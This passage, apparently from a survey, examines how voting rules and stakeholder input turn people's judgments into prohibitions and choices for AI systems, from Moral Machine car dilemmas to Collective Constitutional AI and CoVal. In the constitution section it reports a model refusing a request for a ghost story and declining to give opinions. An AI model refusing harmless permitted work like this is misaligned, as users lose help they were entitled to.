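Since an impact adds up features over all queries, a limit on it generally can't forbid one particular choice. The linear program over occupancy measures can forbid one, so a designer could combine its bans with a minimum welfare for each group. A few things, such as touching people, would then be strictly banned, and harm limits would cover everything else. However, acting at random could break the bans, so there would no longer be a guarantee that at least one policy is permitted.

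## Survey studies in which learned models of people vote

If the prohibitions rule out all of an agent's options, it still has to do something, even if it only stands still. Noothigattu and colleagues designed their voting system for self-driving cars with such cases in mind. The car resorts to the vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't determine what to do. The voters are models of 1,303,778 people who used Moral Machine, a website about unavoidable accidents.

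### From survey answers to one set of weights

In each dilemma on the website, a car's brakes have failed and the user chooses between two outcomes, such as killing three pedestrians or swerving and killing two passengers. A session has 13 dilemmas. The data contain 18,254,285 choices, or about 14 per person.

The system describes each outcome $x$ by 23 features. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, how many victims there are of each of 20 types (such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs), and the total number. Person $i$ has a weight for each feature, and these weights form a list $\beta_i$. The model assumes that the person values outcome $x$ at $\beta_i \cdot x$ plus random noise, so the probability of choosing $x$ over $z$ is

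$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A difference in value of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 3 gives 99.9%. The learning algorithm looks for the weights that make each person's recorded choices most probable.

The system then averages everyone's weights:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i.$$

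In an emergency, the car computes $\hat\beta \cdot x$ for each available outcome and picks the outcome with the highest value. Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights because they think a car can't evaluate over a million models in a split second. But a random sample of 10,000 models would usually estimate the vote to within one percentage point, and comparing two outcomes with this sample would take fewer than half a million multiplications.

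### Why the common voting rules agree

Averaging also removes the need to choose a voting rule. The summary model assigns a probability to every ranking of the options, and the system treats each probability as the share of the population that holds that ranking. Option a *swap-dominates* option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. With three options, for example, the ranking a, b, c must be at least as common as b, a, c.

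Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a swap-dominates b, no reasonable voting rule chooses b and rejects a. A reasonable rule here treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalizes an option because someone ranks it higher. Suppose such a rule chose b and rejected a. Raising b and lowering a in some of the rankings can turn the whole set of rankings into the original set with a and b exchanged. These changes only help b and hurt a, so b must still win and a must still lose. But because the rule treats options alike, it must now choose a, which is a contradiction.

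In the summary model, the option with the highest $\hat\beta \cdot x$ swap-dominates all the others. Plurality voting, Borda's method and most other familiar rules therefore rank it first or tied for first. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the result to weaker kinds of dominance. For many rules, it is enough that the majority preferences between pairs of options never form a cycle.

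This agreement holds only for the summary model. The original 1.3 million models could disagree in ways that make Borda's method and plurality voting give different answers, but the system averages them into the summary model before it applies any rule.

### How accurate the models are

To test the learning step, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They ran elections among five options using Borda's method and checked how often the learned models produced the same winner as the true weights.

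| Simulated population | 30 choices per voter | 100 choices per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters, 10 features | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 voters, 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Moral Machine has far more voters, but also more features and only about 14 choices per person, too few to determine 23 weights. Unless the dilemmas are very repetitive, some set of weights fits all 14 answers, and doubling those weights fits them even better, so there is no best-fitting set. The size of the weights therefore depends on something other than the answers, such as a penalty on large weights or when the algorithm stops. This affects the result because people with larger weights have more influence on the average.

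For the real data, the researchers compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual models. In 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. The summary model therefore closely matches the individual models, but the test can't show how well those models match the people, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted in the test cases. When Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual weights to Moral Machine answers, the weights predicted only about 60% of new choices.

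Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise from careless answers. As with Condorcet's argument, this can improve the estimate of average opinion but can't show that the opinion is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. Averaging more answers there would only measure the prejudice more precisely.

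### What averaging hides

Suppose two options differ only in that the first has one unit more of some feature. For 60% of voters the feature has a weight of +1, and for the other 40% it has a weight of −3. The average weight is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-3) = -0.6,$$

so the summary model picks the second option, which the minority prefers. It even implies that 73% of people prefer it, since $\Phi(0.6) \approx 0.73$. But according to the individual models, the average probability of choosing the first option is

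$$0.6\,\Phi(1) + 0.4\,\Phi(-3) \approx 0.505.$$

The first option therefore wins by 50.5% to 49.5%. If everyone voted for the option they valued more, it would win by 60% to 40%. Such reversals must have been rare in the Moral Machine tests, given the 98.2% agreement. The simulated populations were also unlikely to produce many, because everyone's weights varied around a single center instead of forming opposed camps.

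The minority's weights are three times as large, but as with Wojtowicz and colleagues' weights, this may only mean that its members answer more consistently. If they do care three times as much, that could justify the summary model's choice.

Prohibitions make this problem worse. If someone never accepts a feature, the fit keeps improving as the feature's weight becomes more negative, so the outcome depends on the technical setting that stops the algorithm. If it stops at −10 and everyone else gives the feature a weight of 1, objectors who make up a tenth of the population in effect have a veto, because $0.1 \times (-10) + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.1$. If it stops at −5, the other 90% win.

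### Minorities under averaging

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worry instead that averaging gives minorities too little influence. Their result differs because they require each person's weight vector to have length 1, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights. In their model, a minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, and everyone within a group has the same weights.

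The disagreement between the groups is the angle $\omega$ between their weights. If the options vary equally in all directions, the groups disagree on a share $\omega/180^\circ$ of choices. The average lies at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's weights, where

$$\tan \psi = \frac{\alpha \sin \omega}{1 - \alpha + \alpha \cos \omega},$$

and the minority wins a share $\psi/\omega$ of the disputed choices. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

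| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputed choices the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall is greatest when the groups disagree about almost everything.

These figures assume honest reports. If the groups' views are at right angles and the minority reports whatever moves the average furthest toward its own view, the majority can shift its report about 25° in the other direction so that the average matches its true weights exactly. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither group would want to change. No such equilibrium exists if the groups are similar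 in size and nearly opposed. With a 30% minority, there is none when the groups' views are about 155° or more apart.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members needn't coordinate, because a report that helps the group also helps each member. This seems doubtful for Moral Machine, where one person's answers barely affect the average. The website was originally built to study how people make such decisions, so its users also had little reason to answer strategically. Strategic answers are a more serious worry for a system with a few dozen stakeholders who know that an algorithm will use their answers.

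This minority would do worse if the average were replaced with a majority vote among each person's model on each dilemma, because it would lose every dispute even when everyone was honest. It would also lose every dispute if the designer took the median of each weight, although the median does remove an individual's incentive to lie. A random dictatorship would give the minority exactly 30% of disputed choices, but a randomly chosen stranger's opinion would then decide who dies. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any mechanism can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and suggest that people may also need ways to discuss them.

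### Which voting rules withstand prediction errors

When there are few voters and decisions aren't urgent, a designer can let every model vote on every decision instead of averaging the models. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, use this approach, called virtual democracy, in a system that allocates food donations. They study which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true rankings.

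They assume that the probability of predicting a ranking $\sigma$ for someone whose true ranking is $\sigma^*$ is proportional to

$$\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)},$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs of options in the wrong order. As $\varphi$ approaches 0, the predictions become perfect, and at 1 they are random. The model puts two options that are adjacent in the true ranking in the right order with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$. It rarely confuses options that are far apart.

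Borda's method withstands such errors well. If one option's average score is far enough above another's, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. But Kahng and colleagues also prove that errors can make any rule that follows pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking give the wrong result, even if the true majorities are large, and that adding voters doesn't prevent this.

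The following example, based on their proof, shows why. There are ten options, and $\varphi = 0.5$. Option x is the first choice of 60% of voters, who rank y second. The other 40% rank y first and x last. Since x and y are adjacent for the first group, the models predict that group's preference correctly only two thirds of the time. For the second group they are right 99% of the time. The predicted support for x is therefore

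$$0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.008 \approx 0.40,$$

so a 60% majority for x appears as a 60% majority for y. Borda's method isn't affected, but only because it ranks y above x even with the true rankings, giving y an average of 8.4 points and x 5.4. The theorem shows that errors rarely change Borda's answer, which isn't the same as showing that the answer is right.

In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Borda's method made no mistakes when $\varphi$ was 0.3 or lower. With noisier predictions, it quickly became more reliable as the gap between two options' scores grew.

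A vote on a single ban has only two possible results, so Borda's method and majority rule give the same outcome. But a similar bias can arise if the models predict one side better than the other. Suppose 60% of people oppose a ban, and the models correctly predict 65% of the opponents' votes and 95% of the supporters' votes. The predicted opposition is then only 41%, and the ban passes. A designer should therefore check accuracy separately for each group, since the overall accuracy of 77% wouldn't reveal the problem.

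### Borrowing answers from other people

The system can make better use of each person's 14 answers if it also learns from other people's answers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) assumes that people's weights come from a common distribution, so millions of answers help estimate each person's weights. Noothigattu and colleagues report that this improves predictions of Moral Machine choices.

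In a simple version, the estimate is a compromise between a person's own answers and the group average:

$$\tilde\beta_i = k\,\beta_i + (1-k)\,\bar\beta,$$

where $k$ is closer to 1 when the person has given more answers. This usually reduces error, but it can distort a vote. In the earlier example with weights of +1 and −3, the average was −0.6. If $k = 0.3$, a member of the 60% majority gets a weight of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-0.6) = -0.12$, and a member of the minority gets −1.32. Every model now favors the minority's option, although most people prefer the other one. Borrowing from people in the same camp would avoid this, but the designer has to identify the camps first.

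All of these models treat inconsistent answers as noise around fixed weights. Someone with a weight of +1 would answer the same question differently on two occasions about 27% of the time. About 14 answers per person are too few to tell whether people are wavering at random or changing their minds. If people do change their minds, their models keep casting the old votes until those people are surveyed again.

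*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that the utilities inferred from Moral Machine answers measure only what people prefer. The utility that utilitarians want to maximize is something valuable in itself, so maximizing the inferred utilities doesn't make a decision ethical by their standard.

### Country models that share the decisions

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) responds to Feffer and colleagues by keeping the models separate and sharing influence across a series of decisions. In each round, every voter approves some of the available options. A group with 30% of the voters that agrees in every round should get its way in about 30% of them. The paper studies three rules that aim for this.

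| Rule | How it shares influence | What it must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Each decision adds a load of 1, divided among its supporters, and the rule keeps the highest load low | nothing |
| Method of Equal Shares | Voters start with equal budgets and pay for decisions they approve | the number of rounds |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Maximizes total satisfaction, where a voter's $k$th approved decision adds only $1/k$ | every ballot in every round |

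Suppose six voters always want one option and four always want another. Under Sequential Phragmén, a decision for the larger group adds a load of $1/6$ to each member, while a decision for the smaller group adds $1/4$. The larger group wins the first round because $1/6$ is less than $1/4$. A second win would raise its members' loads to $1/3$, which is more than $1/4$, so the smaller group wins the second round. After five rounds, the larger group has won three and the smaller group two.

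Chandak and colleagues prove that Sequential Phragmén also protects groups that agree only some of the time. If a share $\alpha$ of the voters agrees in a share $\beta$ of the rounds, then in a share $\alpha\beta$ of all rounds, apart from rounding, at least one member of the group approves the decision, though it could be a different member each time. Proportional Approval Voting guarantees that some single member approves that many decisions. No rule that decides each round before seeing later ballots can guarantee this, so an agent that handles dilemmas as they arise can only offer a weaker guarantee.

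They tested the rules on Moral Machine data. Since 13 answers per person are too few to train a good individual model, they trained one model for each of 197 countries and gave each country one vote. In each of 100 rounds, every country's model approved its top-ranked outcome out of 100. For comparison, a combined model trained on 100 answers from each country also chose an outcome in each round.

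The combined model chose the same outcome as ordinary approval voting, which picks the outcome with the most approvals, in 84% of rounds. Both distributed satisfaction much less equally than the three proportional rules and two similar ones. The country at the 25th percentile of satisfaction was also more satisfied under the proportional rules. So training on equal amounts of data from each country didn't give the countries proportional influence.

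The researchers chose outcomes on which the countries disagreed, because countries usually have very similar preferences over random ones. The voting rule may therefore matter much less in ordinary dilemmas. They also counted a country as satisfied only if its model's first choice won, so a win for its second choice out of 100 counted the same as a win for its last. Minorities within a country have no vote of their own.

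Real ballots provide some further support. Chandak and colleagues reran 2022 elections from California and Colorado, treating the contests on each ballot as a series of decisions. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more equally among voters than the method actually used, and average satisfaction barely fell.

Under any proportional rule, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Under Sequential Phragmén, a voter who expects a favorite to win anyway can pretend not to support it, avoid a share of its load and have more influence on later selections.

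Like lotteries, proportional influence is a poor fit for outright bans, because a group that forbids an action would consider its ban violated in every round where the agent takes that action. It is better suited to choosing among options that every group permits.

### Voting as a fallback

A designer can use the vote only for choices that the prohibitions leave open. Noothigattu and colleagues see this as a major advantage of their system, because the legal or ethical principles then don't have to be complete. The designer can add principles over time, and the agent can still decide when the principles don't determine a choice.

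They describe a kidney exchange project by Freedman and colleagues that uses people's preferences in a similarly limited role. Kidney exchanges arrange swaps between patients whose willing donors don't match them. The algorithm first finds the sets of swaps that give the most patients a kidney, and uses preferences only to break ties. To learn the preferences, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient. They gave each type a weight such that the probability of preferring type $a$ to type $b$ is

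$$\frac{w_a}{w_a + w_b},$$

and the algorithm picks the tied set with the highest total weight.

Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights measure popularity rather than the benefit of a transplant. If 90% of people prefer a young patient to an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times as high, even if everyone thinks the difference is small. If the weights are 9 for a young patient, 3 for a middle type and 1 for an old patient, then one young and two old patients total 11 and beat three middle patients, who total 9, although nobody was asked to compare those groups. The weights' limited role does reduce the harm they can do, since a bad set can't lower the number of transplants.

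A vote that only breaks ties among permitted options can't override any group's prohibitions. When no permitted option remains, the vote instead decides whose prohibition to break. Survey models have an advantage in this case, because Moral Machine asks people to compare terrible outcomes that demonstrators mostly avoid. But Feffer (2023), in a summary also titled *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, points out that the survey left out options a real car might have, such as warning the pedestrians or using an emergency brake.

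Some prohibitions should probably still apply when the agent falls back on a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether a car should consider gender or profession in deciding who lives, yet their system has weights for both. A designer could forbid every vote from using those features. This would never leave the car without an option, because it restricts only the reasons for choosing.

The fallback can also give groups a reason to create a deadlock by misreporting what they forbid. When the delivery robot's three groups report honestly, the union rule leaves waiting as the only option. Suppose group B, which has 70 of the 100 people, would rather the robot walked between people talking. If B falsely forbids waiting, no option remains, so the robot holds a vote with one vote per person. B wins, and the robot breaks the prohibitions of both A and C. Limiting the vote to the options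 that the fewest groups forbid would prevent this, because two groups forbid walking between people talking, while taking the lift, waiting and passing behind a seated person are each forbidden by only one. B could still gain by misreporting if it preferred the lift to waiting, but the robot would then break only C's prohibition.

Learning errors can also cause deadlocks. In the earlier example of nine groups under the union rule, false bans alone would leave about half of the robot's decisions to a vote meant for emergencies. Before adding a fallback, a designer should therefore measure how often the robot would use it, and reduce the false bans unless such use would be rare.

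## Projects in which stakeholders set the rules

Kahng and colleagues' work on voting rules grew out of a project with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a grocer or other donor has surplus food, a dispatcher chooses a charity to receive it, and a volunteer delivers it. Choosing a nearby charity saves the volunteer time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the charities with the greatest need may be farther away. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how people involved in the service built voter models to settle this trade-off.

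### Food donations in Pittsburgh

The project had 23 voters: the three staff members who oversee matching, eight people from charities, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Everyone except the staff had answered an email to the nonprofit's contacts. All but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food had no vote. The charities' employees represented them, because the nonprofit didn't have their contact details and Lee and colleagues thought these recipients knew too little about how the service runs.

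Each participant chose between two invented charities 40 to 50 times. The charities differed on eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received a donation. A linear model like that of Noothigattu and colleagues then estimated how much each factor mattered to the participant. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rule by assigning points to the factors. Of the 15 people who then compared their two models, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. In tests with 14 of them, the learned models predicted 83% of new choices on average, and the scoring rules predicted 78%. Linear models of this kind were far less accurate for Moral Machine.

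A designer's choice between the two methods can change how a person's model votes. One staff member's scoring rule favored poor neighborhoods, but her choices between charities favored short drives, because making those choices reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model learned from her choices. A charity employee kept his scoring rule, which predicted 76% of his choices, over a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case answers.

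Participants also helped decide how much each vote should count. All but one thought this should depend on a person's role. Lee and colleagues averaged their proposals, then divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Voter models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Charities | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
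| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

With one vote per person, the staff would have had 13% of the vote. Participants gave the staff a larger share because the staff run the service and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share.

For each donation, every model ranks the available charities, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice. Voters can't forbid any option, and in Lee and colleagues' test, the only charities excluded from the count were those that couldn't handle the type of food or would close too soon.

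The same weights would have a different effect in a majority vote on bans. If each group voted as a bloc, the staff would need only one other group for a majority, and the other three groups could defeat the staff only by voting together. Donors would then have as much power as charities, with less than half as many votes.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated over five months in 2018.

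| | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality among charities (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of charities that got the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poor areas without making the trips longer. This is good evidence that the old allocations could be improved, but weaker evidence for the value of voting. Choosing charities at random spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether a single staff member's model would have done as well as all 23 combined. The simulation included only some of the practical limits that dispatchers face.

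Participants said that their involvement made both the algorithm and the nonprofit seem fairer. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk." Another trusted the organization less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to income and food access. The staff learned that some volunteers minded long drives less than expected. But the participants had volunteered for the project, and many had worked with the researchers for months, so their trust is weak evidence of how people without a vote would react.

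Lee and colleagues think strategic voting is virtually impossible here, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. This seems too optimistic. A charity in a very poor neighborhood would gain on average from a model that exaggerates the importance of poverty, even if the charity couldn't predict any single decision.

The researchers built the tool into software that 412 Food Rescue already used, but they evaluated it only on past donations and planned to deploy it later. Their results therefore don't show whether dispatchers would keep following its recommendations.

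### A constitution that both opinion groups support

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a language model with a list of principles called a constitution. Each principle is an instruction for choosing between answers, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, created a constitution from public input.

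A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and unclear statements, which left 275.

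Polis sorts people by how they vote, not by who they are. It places them on a two-dimensional map so that people with similar votes are close together, and a clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups. Here it found two, with roughly two thirds of the participants in group A and one third in group B. The researchers gave each statement $s$ a score, called group-aware consensus, by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

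$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

A single group can bring a statement's score close to zero by rejecting it, however popular the statement is elsewhere. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in each group, or about 85% in each if both groups agreed at the same rate. The following invented cases assume that group A has 65% of the people.

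| Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | Score | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 | yes |
| 95% | 78% | 89% | 0.74 | yes |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | no |
| 100% | 40% | 79% | 0.40 | no |

For statements that forbid something, this comes close to the intersection rule. "The AI should not do X" becomes a principle only if both groups broadly support it, so one group's opposition is enough to block it. But the same cutoff applies to statements in favor of a behavior, so disagreement between the groups results in no principle rather than in permission, and the model's behavior then depends on the rest of its training.

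*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is fair because only popular principles get in, but a bare majority isn't enough. Under ordinary majority voting, group A could have passed any statement its members agreed on, and the constitution would have been much longer. The median score was 0.70, so at least half of the statements had at least 70% support in both groups, yet many of these fell below the cutoff.

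Huang and colleagues set the cutoff by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had as many. They chose this cutoff to make the two constitutions comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail, not because of a view about how much consent a rule needs.

The agreement required within each group also depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. With four equally supportive groups, the same cutoff would have required 92% agreement in each. The method also gives little protection to a minority that the algorithm doesn't identify as a group. If 5% of all participants object to a statement, all of them in group A, and everyone else agrees, the score is still 0.92 and the statement passes easily.

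Two of the excluded statements divided the groups. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Because the groups disagreed, the rule kept both out of the constitution. Other statements, including that AI should have emotion and that it should not give advice, failed because few people in either group supported them.

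Huang and colleagues combined similar statements and turned them into 75 principles. Anthropic then trained one model on this public constitution and another on its standard one, keeping everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often encouraged good behavior than discouraged bad behavior.

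The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and math, and human raters found them similarly helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. On harm, the models' ratings differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, so raters would favor one about 53% of the time. The difference was barely significant, and the paper labels the scale as harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another, so it's unclear which model raters found less harmful.

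Oddly, the model trained on the public's principles reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the principles about impartiality, which seem to have made the model decline more often to give opinions. People may want an AI system to follow rules that would prevent it from expressing political opinions as they do.

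Agreement on a general principle can also hide disagreement about particular cases. The public constitution tells the model to choose the response that is "least scary." When a user asked for a scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. Many people who approved the principle may not have wanted it to apply to a ghost story. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest also having people judge particular cases. They left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict and had no direct measure of how closely it followed them, so the principles work more like preferences than bans.

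### Answers that people marked as unacceptable

Dong and colleagues tested their veto rules on CoVal, a dataset that comes closer to recording what people would prohibit in particular cases. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 invented requests to a chatbot. For each request, participants ranked four answers and could mark any as unacceptable. A language model had written the answers to reflect different points of view (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026), which probably produced more disagreement than ordinary chatbot answers would.

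Fourteen people judged the answers to one request about whether people should stop eating beef. Treating each judge as a group shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

| Answer | People who marked it unacceptable | Union rule | Majority rule | Intersection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists considerations and leaves the choice to the individual | 1 | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Defends eating beef as a personal freedom | 1 | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
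| Defends beef as part of many cultures | 4 | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Says people should definitely stop | 9 | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

The union rule leaves the chatbot with no permitted answer because one person rejected all four. That person's explanation, "we all deserve good things," suggests a misunderstanding more than a prohibition. The intersection rule permits even the answer that nine people rejected, because five people accepted everything. Majority rule seems the most sensible here, although one request isn't enough to tell whether it usually is.

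Hitzig and colleagues used a separate task instead of the unacceptable marks. In it, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The criteria often conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

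The full version of the dataset keeps such conflicts and scores an answer by adding up the criteria it meets. If $n$ people gave a criterion an average rating of $\bar r$, it contributes

$$\bar r \times n^{1/4}$$

before the total is rescaled. Only its author rated an added criterion, so one person's 10 contributes as much as an average of 5 from sixteen people. Averaging can also hide strong objections. If twelve people rate a criterion 5 and three rate it −10, the average is 2, so an answer gains points for doing something that a fifth of the raters strongly opposed.

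A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four criteria per request. Language models and human reviewers selected highly rated, compatible criteria. In effect, they chose criteria by average rating and then removed conflicts, much as Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues' method selects compatible regulations. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the result often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant perspectives.

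To check the scores, they asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's average ordering of two answers about 75% of the time. Matching the average does not guarantee that the scores respect different groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that reverses these figures gets both groups badly wrong but still matches the overall 50–50 split.

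OpenAI used input from the same survey to review its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. After internal reviews, it adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company could therefore veto any change, whatever rule was used to combine the participants' views. This may be sensible when the participants are a small sample, but it means none of their prohibitions was binding.

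### Minimum requirements for authorizing a system

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (May 2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues propose instead that stakeholders set the minimum requirements an AI system must meet before anyone may use it for a given purpose. The stakeholders would include the general public where it is affected. They might approve software that filters job applications, for instance, only if tests show that its bias is low enough. Stakeholders may need to vote again if testing leaves it unclear whether the system meets the requirements.

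Bachmann and colleagues suggest using multi-winner voting to choose what to measure, because it selects a fixed number of options and can give different groups fair representation. They suggest setting the required level on each measure at the median of the stakeholders' proposals, which is majority rule for a soft constraint. Suppose five stakeholders would accept a gap in error rates between men and women of at most 1, 2, 5, 8 and 20 percentage points. The union rule uses the strictest limit, 1, and the intersection rule uses the loosest, 20. The median is 5, and any system with a larger gap exceeds the limits of at least three stakeholders.

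The median also makes exaggeration less useful. If the stakeholder who wanted 20 asked for 100 instead, the average would rise from 7.2 to 23.2, while the median would stay at 5. However, setting each limit separately brings back the problem of the three shortcuts, as the next example shows.

| Maximum gap accepted | Gender | Age | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Stakeholder B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
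| Stakeholder C | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A system with a gap of 5 on every measure meets all three medians, but every stakeholder rejects it. Bachmann and colleagues call it an open problem to choose the measures and their limits together, ideally with guarantees of fairness. They haven't tested the proposal with real stakeholders.

### Judgments instead of demonstrations

All of these projects asked people what they wanted instead of inferring prohibitions from their behavior. In Pittsburgh, this was probably an advantage. Of the 380 eligible charities, 103 received nothing during the five months of records. A constraint learner trained on those records could have treated many of them as off limits, although Lee and colleagues attribute the uneven distribution to convenience and to dispatchers remembering recent recipients. But the ghost story shows that things can go wrong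 when people approve a rule without seeing it applied. A designer who has both people's answers and records of their behavior could ask about cases where the two conflict.

The samples also limit how far the results apply. The food project involved a couple of dozen people in one city, and the public constitution came from Americans who already knew about generative AI. CoVal covers more countries, but its about 1,000 participants and invented requests aren't enough to establish what people in each country would forbid. Hitzig and colleagues note that how they recruited people also affected the results.

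None of the projects used the same stakeholders' judgments to compare the union rule, the intersection rule and voting. Anthropic's two models differed both in who wrote the principles and in how the principles were chosen, so comparing the models can't isolate the effect of requiring support from both groups. But Huang and colleagues published their participants' votes. Researchers could use these to write one constitution with every ban either group supports, another with only the bans both groups support, and a third based on a simple majority. They could then train a model on each constitution and ask members of both groups to judge the models' answers.
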